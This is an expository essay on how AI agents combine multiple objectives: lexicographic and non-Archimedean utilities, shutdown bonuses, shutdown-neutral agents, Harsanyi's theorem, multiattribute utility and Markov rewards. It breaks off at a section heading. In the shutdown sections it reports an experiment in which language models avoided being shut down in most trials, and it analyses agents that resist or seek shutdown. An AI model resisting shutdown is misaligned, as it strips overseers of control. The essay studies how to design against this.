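A set point limits how much of a good the agent wants, but not how much effort it puts into getting the amount exactly right. An agent that wants exactly 100 paperclips could keep recounting them, or build a fortress around them, to raise the probability that it has 100 from 99.9% to 99.99%. A tolerance band makes small errors in the count acceptable, but the agent could still put unlimited effort into making sure the count is within the band. It therefore also needs a penalty on effort, or other goals that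 compete for its resources.

### Strict priority

Under a lexicographic order, the agent compares bundles on the most important good and looks at the next good only to break a tie, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then their second. If passing tests ranks above writing documentation, a program that passes 91% of its tests and has no documentation beats one that passes 90% and has a million pages of it.

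This order isn't continuous. The bundles (0.91, 0), (0.901, 0), (0.9001, 0) and so on are all better than (0.9, 10), but the bundle they approach, (0.9, 0), is worse. The order is still separable and homothetic, so its lack of continuity is the only reason Debreu's theorem and the CES result don't apply to it.

When the goods are continuous, no real-valued function can represent the order. The standard argument, which economists usually credit to Debreu, starts by supposing that some function $u$ does. For every $r$ between 0 and 1, the agent prefers $(r, 1)$ to $(r, 0)$, so we can pick a rational number $q(r)$ between $u(r,0)$ and $u(r,1)$. If $r'$ is larger than $r$, the agent prefers $(r', 0)$ to $(r, 1)$, and therefore

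$$q(r) < u(r,1) < u(r',0) < q(r').$$

So every $r$ has a different rational number. But there are uncountably many values of $r$ and only countably many rational numbers, which is a contradiction.

The argument doesn't apply to goods that come in discrete steps. If an agent can pass up to 100 tests and write up to 50 pages, scoring each test at 51 points and each page at 1 point reproduces the lexicographic order exactly.

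For continuous goods, the agent can use a list of numbers, $[r, p]$, and compare lists from left to right. With ordinary numbers, enough copies of any positive number add up to more than any other number, which is called the Archimedean property. These lists don't have it, because $n$ copies of $[0, 1]$ add up to $[0, n]$, which is below $[1, 0]$ for every $n$. Decision theorists therefore call such utilities non-Archimedean. To compare gambles, the agent averages each entry separately and compares the averages from left to right. A single reward per step can't in general reproduce a strict priority between long-run totals.

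### The bonus for accepting shutdown

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) applies this idea to an agent that a person may tell to shut down. The agent should never block a shutdown the person has asked for, or cause one the person hasn't asked for. Its preferences between shutting down and staying on shouldn't depend on the task, and its preferences over task outcomes shouldn't depend on whether it shuts down.

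This mutual independence makes utility a sum of one term for shutdown and one for the task. (With two goods, this usually requires a further condition, but not when one good has only two values, such as on and off, and there are finitely many outcomes.) A fixed shutdown term would favour the same state whatever the person had said. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the term must depend on her instruction. In their construction, the agent gets a bonus $\gamma$ if it does as she asked and nothing otherwise.

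Suppose each task is worth between 0 and 10. A bonus of $\gamma = 11$ is enough to make the agent accept shutdown when one task is at stake. With two tasks, ignoring the shutdown instruction could be worth 20, so the agent may ignore it. Any fixed bonus fails once there are enough tasks, so $\gamma$ has to grow with their number. An infinite bonus also fails, because $\infty + 3$ equals $\infty + 8$ and the obedient agent would value good and poor results equally.

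Benavoli and colleagues solve this with a two-layer utility, $[o, v]$, where $o$ is 1 if the agent obeys and 0 if not, and $v$ is the total value of its tasks. Obeying and completing nothing, $[1, 0]$, ranks above disobeying and completing $k$ perfect tasks, $[0, 10k]$, for every $k$. Among obedient options, $[1, 8]$ ranks above $[1, 3]$. They suggest building in a layered structure instead of learning all of it from comparisons. If the data don't include the instruction, the learned function assigns higher utility to whichever state people preferred more often, and the agent will tend either to resist shutdown or to seek it.

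They call lexicographic utility necessary, but it is necessary only if the values of tasks can add up without limit. The top layer has only two values, so an ordinary function such as $o + v/(1+v)$, whose second term never reaches 1, can produce the same ranking. The two forms treat gambles differently. An agent with the ordinary function would accept a 1% chance of disobeying in order to raise $v$ from 1 to 3, while a lexicographic agent would refuse however much $v$ would rise.

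A weighted sum can also enforce priorities if the task reward has a known limit. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks deference to humans first, followed by keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The combination is a weighted sum with large gaps between some of the weights, although the paper calls it lexicographic. If the task reward lies between $-B$ and $B$, the weight on avoiding irreversible effects must be more than $2B/|c|$ times the weight on the task, where $|c|$ is the size of the smallest effect that the guarantee covers. With $B = 10$, this ratio is 40 for $|c| = 0.5$ and 2,000 for $|c| = 0.01$, and no finite weight is large enough to cover every effect, however small.

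Writing a priority into a prompt is a weaker method. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the models were told to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others reduced its rate to 2%. Thorstad adds that researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply, so some of the resistance may have come from confusion about the instructions.

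### When a strict priority is too strict

If the top good is continuous, exact ties are rare, so the lower goods hardly ever matter. The coding agent would give up all its documentation to raise its pass rate from 90% to 90.001%.

Uncertainty makes this worse, because almost every action has some effect on the probability of a serious harm. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot whose highest rule is "do not kill". Driving always carries a small risk of killing someone, so the robot might refuse to drive out for coffee. They reply that an instruction to shut down is much clearer than a rule against killing, and that people can prepare for its consequences, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. This is a good reason to reserve the top layer for a few clear instructions. But their model treats compliance as certain once the agent chooses it. If one way of doing a task raised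 the probability of losing the shutdown signal by one in a billion, a strictly lexicographic agent would avoid it, however much worse the task went as a result.

A threshold on the top good gives the lower goods more influence. If the designer treated all risks below one in a million as equal, the robot could drive and could choose the quicker of two safe routes. But the limit should apply to the total risk across all trips, because a robot that takes 100,000 trips, each with a risk just under one in a million, has a nearly 10% chance of killing someone.

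Another option is to ignore small differences in the top good. For example, the agent could ignore differences of less than one percentage point in the pass rate and then prefer more pages. This rule can produce cycles in the agent's preferences.

| Program | Tests passed | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| X | 91.2% | 0 |
| Y | 90.6% | 10 |
| Z | 90.0% | 20 |

The agent prefers Y to X and Z to Y because the pass rates in each pair are close. But it prefers X to Z, because their pass rates differ by 1.2 points. No utility function fits this cycle. Rounding every pass rate to the nearest whole percentage removes the cycle but introduces a jump wherever the rounded value changes. The band around a set point doesn't create cycles, because it compares every level with the same target.

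### Acting without a complete ranking

An agent with incomplete preferences may prefer neither of two bundles without being indifferent between them. For example, if the software agent has only a list of separate rewards, it prefers one bundle to another only when that bundle has at least as much of both goods and more of one. It therefore can't rank 20 fixed bugs and 10 pages against 36 fixed bugs and 2 pages. Adding one more fixed bug to the first bundle doesn't change this, but if the agent had been indifferent, it would now prefer the first bundle.

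The agent can still rule out 19 bugs and 10 pages, which is worse than 20 and 10. Rădulescu and colleagues describe software that removes every option that is worse than another in this way and lets the user choose from the rest. This suits a patient who must weigh the chance of a cure against side effects but can't write down a formula for the trade-off. An agent working alone can choose from the remaining options at random or by another rule.

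An agent that chooses at random between options it cannot rank can end up worse off after several choices. It might swap 20 fixed bugs and 10 pages for 36 and 2, and then swap those for 19 and 10, which is worse than what it started with. It can avoid this by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down.

People's preferences may be incomplete too, but developers who collect comparisons usually make them pick one option. Suppose one answer scores 9 for helpfulness and 3 for caution, and another scores 5 and 8. A person who weights helpfulness at 0.6 and caution at 0.4 picks the first answer, but with equal weights she picks the second. If her weights vary from day to day, her choice will sometimes change. Benavoli and colleagues show that she then looks as if she makes random errors, even if she is fully rational about each quality. In their model, an agent that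 is certain of her utility function and sees such errors never defers to her. If she can say that two options are incomparable, and makes no errors otherwise, deferring to her is never worse than acting alone.

### Neutrality about when shutdown happens

Incomplete preferences offer another approach to shutdown. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what would follow from staying on, and will try to get the button pressed if it prefers what would follow from shutting down. It would be neutral only if the two prospects were exactly tied, and a small change in either would break the tie.

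*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. Such an agent prefers five steps with 100 coins to five steps with one coin, but has no preference between either of these and two steps with one coin. An earlier essay, *The Shutdown Problem*, adds a rule called Timestep Dominance. Roughly, the agent rejects an option if another would do at least as well for every possible shutdown time and better for at least one. If disabling its shutdown button costs a coin and brings no offsetting benefit at any given length, the agent won't disable it.

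Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward function to train this behaviour. It reduces the reward for a trajectory length that the agent has chosen often, which encourages the agent to vary the length while still pursuing its goal. Thorstad describes later experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues in small grid worlds, where agents collected coins and could press a button to extend the game. The researchers used two measures:

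$$\text{Neutrality} = -\sum_l P(l)\log_2 P(l), \qquad \text{Usefulness} = \sum_l P(l)\,\frac{\text{expected coins at length } l}{\text{most coins possible at length } l},$$

where $P(l)$ is the probability that the game has length $l$. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

Thorstad objects that such agents give up too much. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100. An agent that plays each game half the time and collects every coin available in it gets perfect scores for neutrality and usefulness, but averages 50.5 coins when it could have had 100. The loss grows without limit as the long game offers more coins.

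He also doubts that the sacrifice is necessary. Thornley's theorem assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what happens afterwards. An agent that respects a request to shut down, like the one with a two-layer utility, violates that assumption once someone has made the request. Thornley answers that it would be hard to train agents to be reliably averse to interfering with the button. If he is right, neutrality may be worth the coins the agent gives up, although developers would still have to show that training can produce neutrality outside grid worlds.

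## Trade-offs under uncertainty

Two agents can rank all certain outcomes the same way and still disagree about gambles, as the two shutdown agents did over a 1% chance of disobeying. AI agents rarely know exactly what their actions will lead to, so a designer also has to decide how they should compare gambles. That decision rules out most ways of rescaling utility, and under some conditions it makes a weighted sum the only way to combine several objectives.

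### How gambles give utility a scale

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) builds a utility scale from one person's preferences among fruits. She likes bananas most and coconuts least, so we give them utilities of 1 and 0. The utility of a strawberry is the probability $s$ at which she is indifferent between getting a strawberry for sure and a gamble that gives a banana with probability $s$ and a coconut otherwise. Strawberries are halfway up her scale if $s$ is 0.5, but close to coconuts if it is 0.1.

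On this scale, the utility of a gamble is always the expected utility of its outcomes. Suppose a strawberry has utility 0.5 and an apple 0.3, and we offer her a coin flip between them. If we replace each fruit with the banana-or-coconut gamble she considers equally good, the flip becomes a 40% chance of a banana and a 60% chance of a coconut. So its utility is 0.4, the average of 0.5 and 0.3.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that such a scale exists exactly when preferences over gambles meet four conditions. The agent can rank any two gambles, and its ranking has no cycles. Mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two gambles never changes which is better (independence). If A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse (continuity). The scale is then fixed except for its zero and its unit.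 Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, warn that people sometimes read too much into this result. The cube of expected utility ranks gambles in the same order, but it is not an average of the outcomes' utilities.

### Independence conditions for several goods

Debreu's theorem gives an additive utility function for certain bundles, but the expected value of that function may rank gambles wrongly. The decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa developed a theory of utility functions that rank both correctly. It relies on three conditions:

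- **Preferential independence:** when outcomes are certain, a pair of goods is separable from the others.
- **Utility independence:** the agent's ranking of gambles over one good doesn't depend on the fixed amounts of the others.
- **Additive independence:** the agent's ranking of gambles depends only on the chances for each good taken separately, and not on which amounts occur together.

Suppose there are two goods, each utility independent of the other, and set $u(x_0, y_0) = 0$ at some starting bundle. Changing $y$ can then only stretch and shift the agent's utility for $x$, and the same holds with the goods reversed. Keeney (1971), in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, shows that this gives two expressions for the same utility:

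$$u(x,y) = f(y)\,u(x,y_0) + u(x_0,y) = g(x)\,u(x_0,y) + u(x,y_0).$$

Rearranging the second equality gives

$$\frac{f(y)-1}{u(x_0,y)} = \frac{g(x)-1}{u(x,y_0)}.$$

The left side doesn't contain $x$ and the right side doesn't contain $y$, so both must equal a constant $k$. Substituting it back gives

$$u(x,y) = u(x,y_0) + u(x_0,y) + k\,u(x,y_0)\,u(x_0,y).$$

If $k$ is zero, utility is additive. Otherwise it is multiplicative, because $1 + ku$ is then the product of one factor for each good. Additive independence implies that $k$ is zero.

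Two versions of the software agent illustrate the difference, on projects where each fixes 10 to 40 bugs and writes 5 to 20 pages. One has the utility $b \times p$ and the other $\ln b + \ln p$. The second utility is the logarithm of the first, so both versions rank bundles the same way when the outcome is certain. The table gives their expected utilities for three coin flips, with each utility scaled so that the worst bundle scores 0 and the best scores 1.

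| Coin flip | Multiplicative agent | Additive agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bugs and 5 pages, or 40 bugs and 20 pages | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 bugs and 20 pages, or 40 bugs and 5 pages | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 10 bugs and 20 pages, or 40 bugs and 6 pages | 0.23 | 0.53 |

The first two flips give the same probabilities for each number of bugs and for each number of pages, so the additive agent is indifferent between them. The multiplicative agent prefers large amounts of both goods to occur in the same outcome. One extra page in the third flip is enough to make the additive agent prefer it to the first, but the multiplicative agent still strongly prefers the first.

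For any number of goods, Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, gives the two forms as

$$u = \sum_i k_i u_i \qquad\text{or}\qquad 1 + ku = \prod_i \left(1 + k\,k_i u_i\right).$$

Each $u_i$ runs from 0 to 1, and $k_i$ is the utility of having the best amount of good $i$ and the worst amount of everything else. If the $k_i$ add up to 1, utility is additive. If they add up to less than 1, $k$ is positive and the goods are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. For the multiplicative software agent, 40 bugs with only 5 pages and 20 pages with only 10 bugs are each worth 0.2, so $k$ is 15. If the $k_i$ add up to more than 1, $k$ is negative and one good partly replaces another. Two backup copies of a file might be worth 0.9 each and 1 together, so $k$ is about −0.99.

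With three or more goods, a utility function must be additive or multiplicative if one good is utility independent of the rest and every pair containing it is preferentially independent. For ten goods, that means checking nine pairs and one set of gambles. Keeney (1974), in *Multiplicative Utility Functions*, considers it reasonable to expect people to make these checks, because each involves trade-offs between only two goods or gambles over only one. With ten goods at five levels each, the multiplicative form has 40 numbers to learn, one more than the additive form. The extra number matters only for gambles. Both forms imply additive preferences over bundles received for certain, so a designer cannot use choices without risk to determine which form is right, however many are observed.

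If every good is utility independent but trade-offs between pairs shift with the other goods, utility takes the multilinear form. Keeney describes a study that fitted this form to 20 US Air Force pilots' judgments of how safe it was to land, given the cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. The researchers compared the fitted functions with each pilot's choices between 40 pairs of situations and found the results satisfactory. In a case with two goods, Keeney interviewed the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Her preferences about shortages and expired blood met the utility independence conditions, so he could use the two-good formula.

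### Harsanyi's theorem

An agent may also have to combine whole utility functions. A household robot might serve two people, and a coding agent might have one utility function for speed and another for security. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, starts from three premises:

- Each person's preferences over gambles meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
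- The preferences that combine them meet the same conditions.
- If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, the combined preferences are indifferent too (Pareto indifference).

The combined utility $W$ must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant:

$$W = w_1U_1 + w_2U_2 + \cdots + w_nU_n + c.$$

The weights are positive if we also require the agent to prefer any gamble that someone prefers and nobody opposes. Pitis applies the theorem to an AI agent's objectives without this requirement, so that the agent can give negative weight to, for example, a sociopath's preferences.

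Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that needs only a few coin flips. Suppose a robot serves Ann and Bob. Let $W(s,t)$ be its utility when Ann's utility is $s$ and Bob's is $t$, both between 0 and 1, with $W(0,0) = 0$. One coin flip leads to $(s,t)$ or $(0,0)$, and another leads to $(s,0)$ or $(0,t)$. Ann's expected utility is $s/2$ in both flips and Bob's is $t/2$, so neither minds which flip the robot chooses. The robot must therefore be indifferent as well:

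$$\tfrac12 W(s,t) = \tfrac12 W(s,0) + \tfrac12 W(0,t).$$

Ann is also indifferent between having utility $s$ for certain and having a chance $s$ of utility 1, with 0 otherwise. If Bob gets 0 in every case, the robot must again agree, so $W(s,0) = s\,W(1,0)$. The same argument works for Bob, and combining the results gives

$$W(s,t) = w_A s + w_B t, \qquad w_A = W(1,0),\quad w_B = W(0,1).$$

This version assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur with any outcome for Bob. The theorem holds without that assumption, but the weights may not be unique.

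The robot therefore trades Ann's utility for Bob's at a fixed rate, however much each of them has. If it instead maximized the expected product $s \times t$, it would value a coin flip between $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$ at 0.5 and one between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ at 0, even though Ann and Bob are each indifferent between the two flips. But the fixed rate applies only to utilities, not to the hours the robot spends helping each person. If each person's utility is the square root of those hours, a robot with equal weights divides its time equally.

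The weights depend on how we scale each person's utility. Doubling the numbers on Ann's scale halves her weight, so "equal weights" has no meaning until we decide how to compare her scale with Bob's. The economist Amartya Sen also objected that these utilities represent attitudes to gambles and may not measure how well off people are. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this with a utility equal to the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of 4.47, while one person with 10 and another with none have a total of 3.16. A person with this utility function would also turn down a double-or-nothing bet on their own well-being. So under Harsanyi's premises, if everyone has the same utility function, the agent's aversion to inequality comes from people's aversion to risk.

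Debreu's theorem is much less restrictive. Applied to Ann's and Bob's utilities, it gives

$$W = F\big(f_A(U_A) + f_B(U_B)\big),$$

where $F$ can be any increasing function, because it doesn't affect the ranking of certain outcomes. For the two software agents, the sum of logarithms was the same and only $F$ differed. In Harsanyi's theorem, gambles have already fixed the scales of $U_A$, $U_B$ and $W$, so only straight lines remain. Pitis puts the point in reverse. If a designer adds up curved functions of the individual utilities, then the utilities or their total can't all be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

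### Ways to avoid fixed weights

The theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Suppose the robot can give Ann and Bob 6 units of utility each, or place a bet that gives one of them 10 and the other nothing, depending on tomorrow's weather. Each is 80% sure of winning, so each expects 8 units from the bet and prefers it. A robot that weights them equally would refuse, because the bet yields a total of 10 units instead of 12 whatever the weather. Mongin and Pivato present the general result. If two people have different utility functions and agree on the ranking of at least one pair of options, an expected-utility maximizer can respect all their unanimous preferences only if their probabilities are identical.

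Pitis suggests working out what each person would prefer if they shared the agent's probabilities. The theorem then holds, but the agent rejects a bet that both people want. A less intrusive option is to follow a unanimous preference only when people also agree on the probabilities, which allows the agent to average their beliefs and their utilities separately.

Fairness is another reason to reject the premises. Suppose the robot has one free hour to spend on either Ann or Bob. With equal weights, choosing Ann, choosing Bob and flipping a coin are equally good. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that flipping a coin seems fairer. An agent that prefers to flip violates the independence condition, under which a mixture of two equally good options is no better than either. It also has trouble sticking to the result. If the coin favours Ann, the robot faces the original choice again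 and has the same reason to flip, unless it considers that Bob has already had his chance.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that rational agents don't have to maximize expected utility, and that designers could build AI tools whose preferences are coherent only locally. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't constrain such a tool, but its designer needs another rule for comparing gambles.

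Weighted sums are hard to avoid even when preferences can be incomplete. In *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon represent each person's preferences, and the combined preferences, by sets of utility functions. Roughly speaking, each function in the combined set must be a weighted sum of functions from the individual sets, but the weights can differ between functions. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) proves a complementary result from a different unanimity principle. Whichever one function we pick from each person's set, the combined set must include a weighted sum of those functions.

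### Averaging before or after applying utility

An agent can evaluate a gamble by averaging the outcomes and then applying its utility function, or by applying the function to each outcome and then averaging. The two methods can give different results when utility isn't linear. Rădulescu and colleagues call the first criterion scalarised expected returns and the second expected scalarised returns.

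Consider an agent whose utility is the smaller of the amounts of two goods. It can have 4 units of each for certain, or flip a coin between $(10, 0)$ and $(0, 10)$.

| Order | Coin flip | Certain (4, 4) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, then take the minimum | $\min(5, 5) = 5$ | 4 | coin flip |
| Take the minimum, then average | $\tfrac12(0) + \tfrac12(0) = 0$ | 4 | certain (4, 4) |

The right order depends on what the user ends up with. If the agent faces this choice 100 times and the user keeps the total, flipping yields about 500 units of each good instead of 400, so it makes sense to average first. If there is only one flip, the user is certain to end up with none of one good. Rădulescu and colleagues make the same distinction between commuters. Someone with a monthly travel budget can judge a policy by its average over the month, but someone who must never be late needs to judge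 every trip.

Averaging first also hides risk. *Preference Models of Environmental Impact* (Keeney, 1976) compares a policy that kills half the fish in a stream with one that has an even chance of killing all of them or none. Both kill half on average, so an agent that averages first ranks them equally, although most people would prefer the certain loss.

If the two goods are Ann's and Bob's utilities, an agent that uses the minimum conflicts with one of Harsanyi's premises whether it takes the minimum before or after averaging over outcomes. Ann and Bob both prefer a coin flip between $(10,0)$ and $(0,10)$ to a certain $(4,4)$, because each expects 5 units from the flip instead of 4. An agent that takes the minimum first chooses $(4,4)$ against both their preferences. An agent that averages first agrees with them but violates independence, since it values $(10,0)$ and $(0,10)$ at 0 each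 and a flip between them at 5. A weighted sum gives the same result in either order and avoids both conflicts, but an agent with equal weights would also prefer a certain $(10,0)$ to $(4,4)$.

### Separating risk aversion from substitution

A single parameter often controls both how an agent trades off goods and how it treats risk. If utility is a sum of power functions with exponent $\rho$, relative risk aversion is $1-\rho$, the reciprocal of the elasticity of substitution. Under this form, a designer can't build an agent that switches easily between tasks but avoids risk to its total output.

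An outer function separates risk aversion from substitution when the agent receives all the goods at once. We can combine the goods into a CES total $\varphi$ and let the agent maximize the expected value of $\varphi^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$, or of $\ln\varphi$ if $\gamma = 1$. The agent then values the earlier coin flip, between 1 unit of each task and 4 of each, as much as a certain 2.5 units of each when $\gamma = 0$, but only as much as a certain 1.6 when $\gamma = 2$. Changing $\gamma$ doesn't affect how the agent divides its hours. So we can't tell from a language model's risk aversion alone how readily it would substitute one good for another.

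The same link appears when the goods are amounts of one thing at different times and the agent maximizes an expected discounted sum. Epstein and Zin (1989), in *Substitution, Risk Aversion, and the Temporal Behavior of Consumption and Asset Returns*, break it by defining utility recursively:

$$V_t = \Big[(1-\beta)\,c_t^{\,\rho} + \beta\,M_t^{\,\rho}\Big]^{1/\rho}, \qquad M_t = \Big(\mathbb{E}_t\big[V_{t+1}^{\,1-\gamma}\big]\Big)^{1/(1-\gamma)}.$$

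Here $c_t$ is what the agent receives now, $\beta$ is the weight on the future, and $M_t$ is the certain amount the agent considers as good as its uncertain future. A power mean with parameter $\gamma$ averages over the uncertain outcomes to give $M_t$, and a CES function with parameter $\rho$ then combines the present $c_t$ with the future $M_t$. If $\gamma = 1 - \rho$, the agent makes the same choices as under ordinary expected utility.

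Suppose $\beta = \tfrac12$ and $\rho = -1$, and the agent gets 2 units today and either 1 or 4 tomorrow, with even chances. At $\gamma = 2$, tomorrow's gamble is worth a guaranteed 1.6 units, and the whole plan is worth 1.78. At $\gamma = 5$, these figures fall to 1.19 and 1.49. The change in $\gamma$ doesn't affect how the agent trades guaranteed units today for guaranteed units tomorrow.

As a side effect of the separation, the agent can care about when it learns the result of a gamble. Suppose the agent with $\gamma = 5$ gets 2 units on each of the first two days and either 1 or 4 on the third, depending on a coin toss. Working backwards through the formula, we find that it would give up about 2.6% of its units on every day to see the coin land on the second day instead of the third, even if it couldn't use the information.

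Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) explain in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk* that standard models can't in general combine three properties: separate attitudes to time and risk, indifference to when uncertainty resolves, and sticking to a plan as events unfold. They cite an estimate that consumers in one influential Epstein–Zin model would give up about 30% of their lifetime consumption to resolve all risk early. They also cite an experiment in which roughly 40% of participants were indifferent to the timing. They study an alternative that keeps the first two properties but may lead the agent to abandon its plans, and find conditions on investment returns under which the agent never does. When those conditions fail, the welfare loss in their calibrated simulations ranges from very small to about 4%.

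Chang (2026), in *Portfolio Optimization under Recursive Utility via Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with an Epstein–Zin objective to invest in 110 South Korean funds. Since a trading agent consumes nothing, Chang used a notional share of its wealth for $c_t$. Over ten test periods, the agents' average Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to volatility, was 2.07, compared with 1.22 for agents trained on discounted returns. The results varied widely between periods, each of which had only one training run. Dividing the money equally among the funds did better, with ratios of 2.3 to 2.7. The agents trained on discounted returns also had no risk aversion in their objective, so their lower scores don't establish that separating risk aversion from substitution helped.

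## Trade-offs over time and the limits of Markov rewards

An agent that acts over many steps has to make trade-offs between steps as well as between goods. Reinforcement learning usually does this with the return, the discounted sum of rewards. If we treat the reward at each step as a separate good, the return is an additive utility function, so it assumes that every group of steps is separable. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, the agent would give up 0.81 points at one step for 1 point two steps later, whatever it earns at any other step. A constant discount factor adds the assumption that this exchange rate depends only on the length of the delay.

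Work that has value only when finished doesn't fit this pattern. Suppose an agent has five hours and two projects, a parser and a website. Each takes four hours and is worth 10 points when finished and nothing before then. If the designer rewards each hour of work with 2.5 points, every split of the five hours earns the same total, 12.5. But spending four hours on the parser and one on the website produces a finished parser worth 10 points, while spending three on the parser and two on the website produces nothing of value.

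The designer could instead give 10 points when the agent completes a project's fourth hour. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, so it can include this bonus only if the state records the hours spent on each project. Whether a Markov reward can express a goal therefore depends partly on what the state records.

### The Markov Reward Theorem

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward captures everything we mean by goals and purposes. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out the conditions under which it is true. They describe a goal as a ranking of gambles over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions.

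Their first four conditions are those of von Neumann and Morgenstern: completeness, no cycles, independence and continuity. These are enough to give each history $h$ a utility $u(h)$, and we can then define the reward for each step as the change in utility when that step is added to the history. For the parser, this reward is zero for the first three hours and 10 points for the fourth. But calculating it may require remembering the entire history.

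The fifth condition, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, removes the need for that memory. Let $A$ and $B$ be two possible futures, and let $t \cdot A$ be the future in which step $t$ comes first and $A$ follows. The condition requires that putting $t$ in front of both futures multiplies the strength of the agent's preference between them by a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, which can depend on the step but not on the futures. For example, suppose a coin toss will give the agent either a good week or a bad week, and one of the two must begin with an hour of queueing. If $t$ is that hour and $\gamma(t) = 1$, the agent must be indifferent between adding it to the good week and adding it to the bad one.

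Bowling and colleagues express strength of preference through gambles:

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}\,(t\cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}\,(t\cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,A.$$

Taking expected utilities and multiplying by $1+\gamma(t)$ gives

$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big(u(A) - u(B)\big).$$

Now let $A$ be any history $h$ and let $B$ be the empty history, with utility zero. If we write $r(t)$ for the utility of step $t$ alone, then

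$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

This is a Markov reward with a discount that can vary from step to step. By the Markov Reward Theorem, such a representation exists if and only if the ranking meets all five conditions. The reward is then unique up to a positive factor. A constant $\gamma(t)$ below 1 gives the usual discounted return, and $\gamma(t) = 1$ gives a plain sum. Rewards after a step with $\gamma(t) = 0$ do not count.

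The two projects violate the fifth condition if the steps record only which project the agent worked on. Three hours on the parser and three hours on the website are equally good futures, because neither finishes a project. If an hour on the parser comes before each, the first is worth 10 points and the second is still worth nothing, so the difference between them grows from 0 to 10, which multiplying by a factor cannot do.

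Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate an earlier result of the same kind. In any finite environment, there is a way to divide policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones such that no Markov reward gives every acceptable policy a higher value than every unacceptable one. Suppose an assistant alternates between two inboxes, and its owner wants it to answer one formally and the other casually but doesn't mind which is which. Each inbox adds its own term to the value $V$ of a policy, so

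$$V(\text{formal, casual}) + V(\text{casual, formal}) = V(\text{formal, formal}) + V(\text{casual, casual}).$$

The two policies on the left therefore can't both beat the two on the right. If the state recorded the tone of the assistant's last answer, a reward for switching tone would be enough.

Abel and Ho also point out that the Markov Reward Theorem depends on how we derive preferences over policies from preferences over histories. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some time on, the histories it produces are always at least as good. Other definitions could change which goals a reward can express.

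### Rewards with a multiplier

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, start from a condition that is easier to judge. Preferences are memoryless if adding the same past to two futures never changes which one the agent prefers. In the language of separability, the future is separable from the past. Together with the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, this gives

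$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(h), \qquad m(t) > 0.$$

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use the term affine-reward Markov decision process for one in which each step has a reward and a multiplier on everything that comes later. The formula has the same form as the one in the Markov Reward Theorem, except that the multiplier can be larger than 1. Bowling and colleagues later proved that the two conditions are equivalent if $\gamma(t)$ is allowed to exceed 1.

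Agents with constant absolute risk aversion, like those in Forethought's proposal, need such multipliers. Suppose an agent's utility for a total gain of $w$ is $1 - 2^{-w}$. If the future alone has utility $u$, gaining 1 unit first changes this to $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 u$, and losing 1 unit first changes it to $-1 + 2u$. Past gains never affect the agent's choices, so its preferences are memoryless, but the multiplier on $u$ is ½ after the gain and 2 after the loss.

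A plain sum of rewards requires a stronger condition, additivity. Roughly, replacing one future with another must matter equally whatever came before, which makes every multiplier 1. The agent can then improve one part of a task without considering the rest. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh couldn't get this result by applying Debreu's theorem to moments, because many combinations of steps are impossible: each step must begin in the state where the previous one ended.

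Some goals depend only on the state the agent ends up in, as in chess but not in figure skating. For these goals, the utility of a path is $\phi(\text{end}) - \phi(\text{start})$, where $\phi$ gives each state a value.

### Objectives with different discount rates

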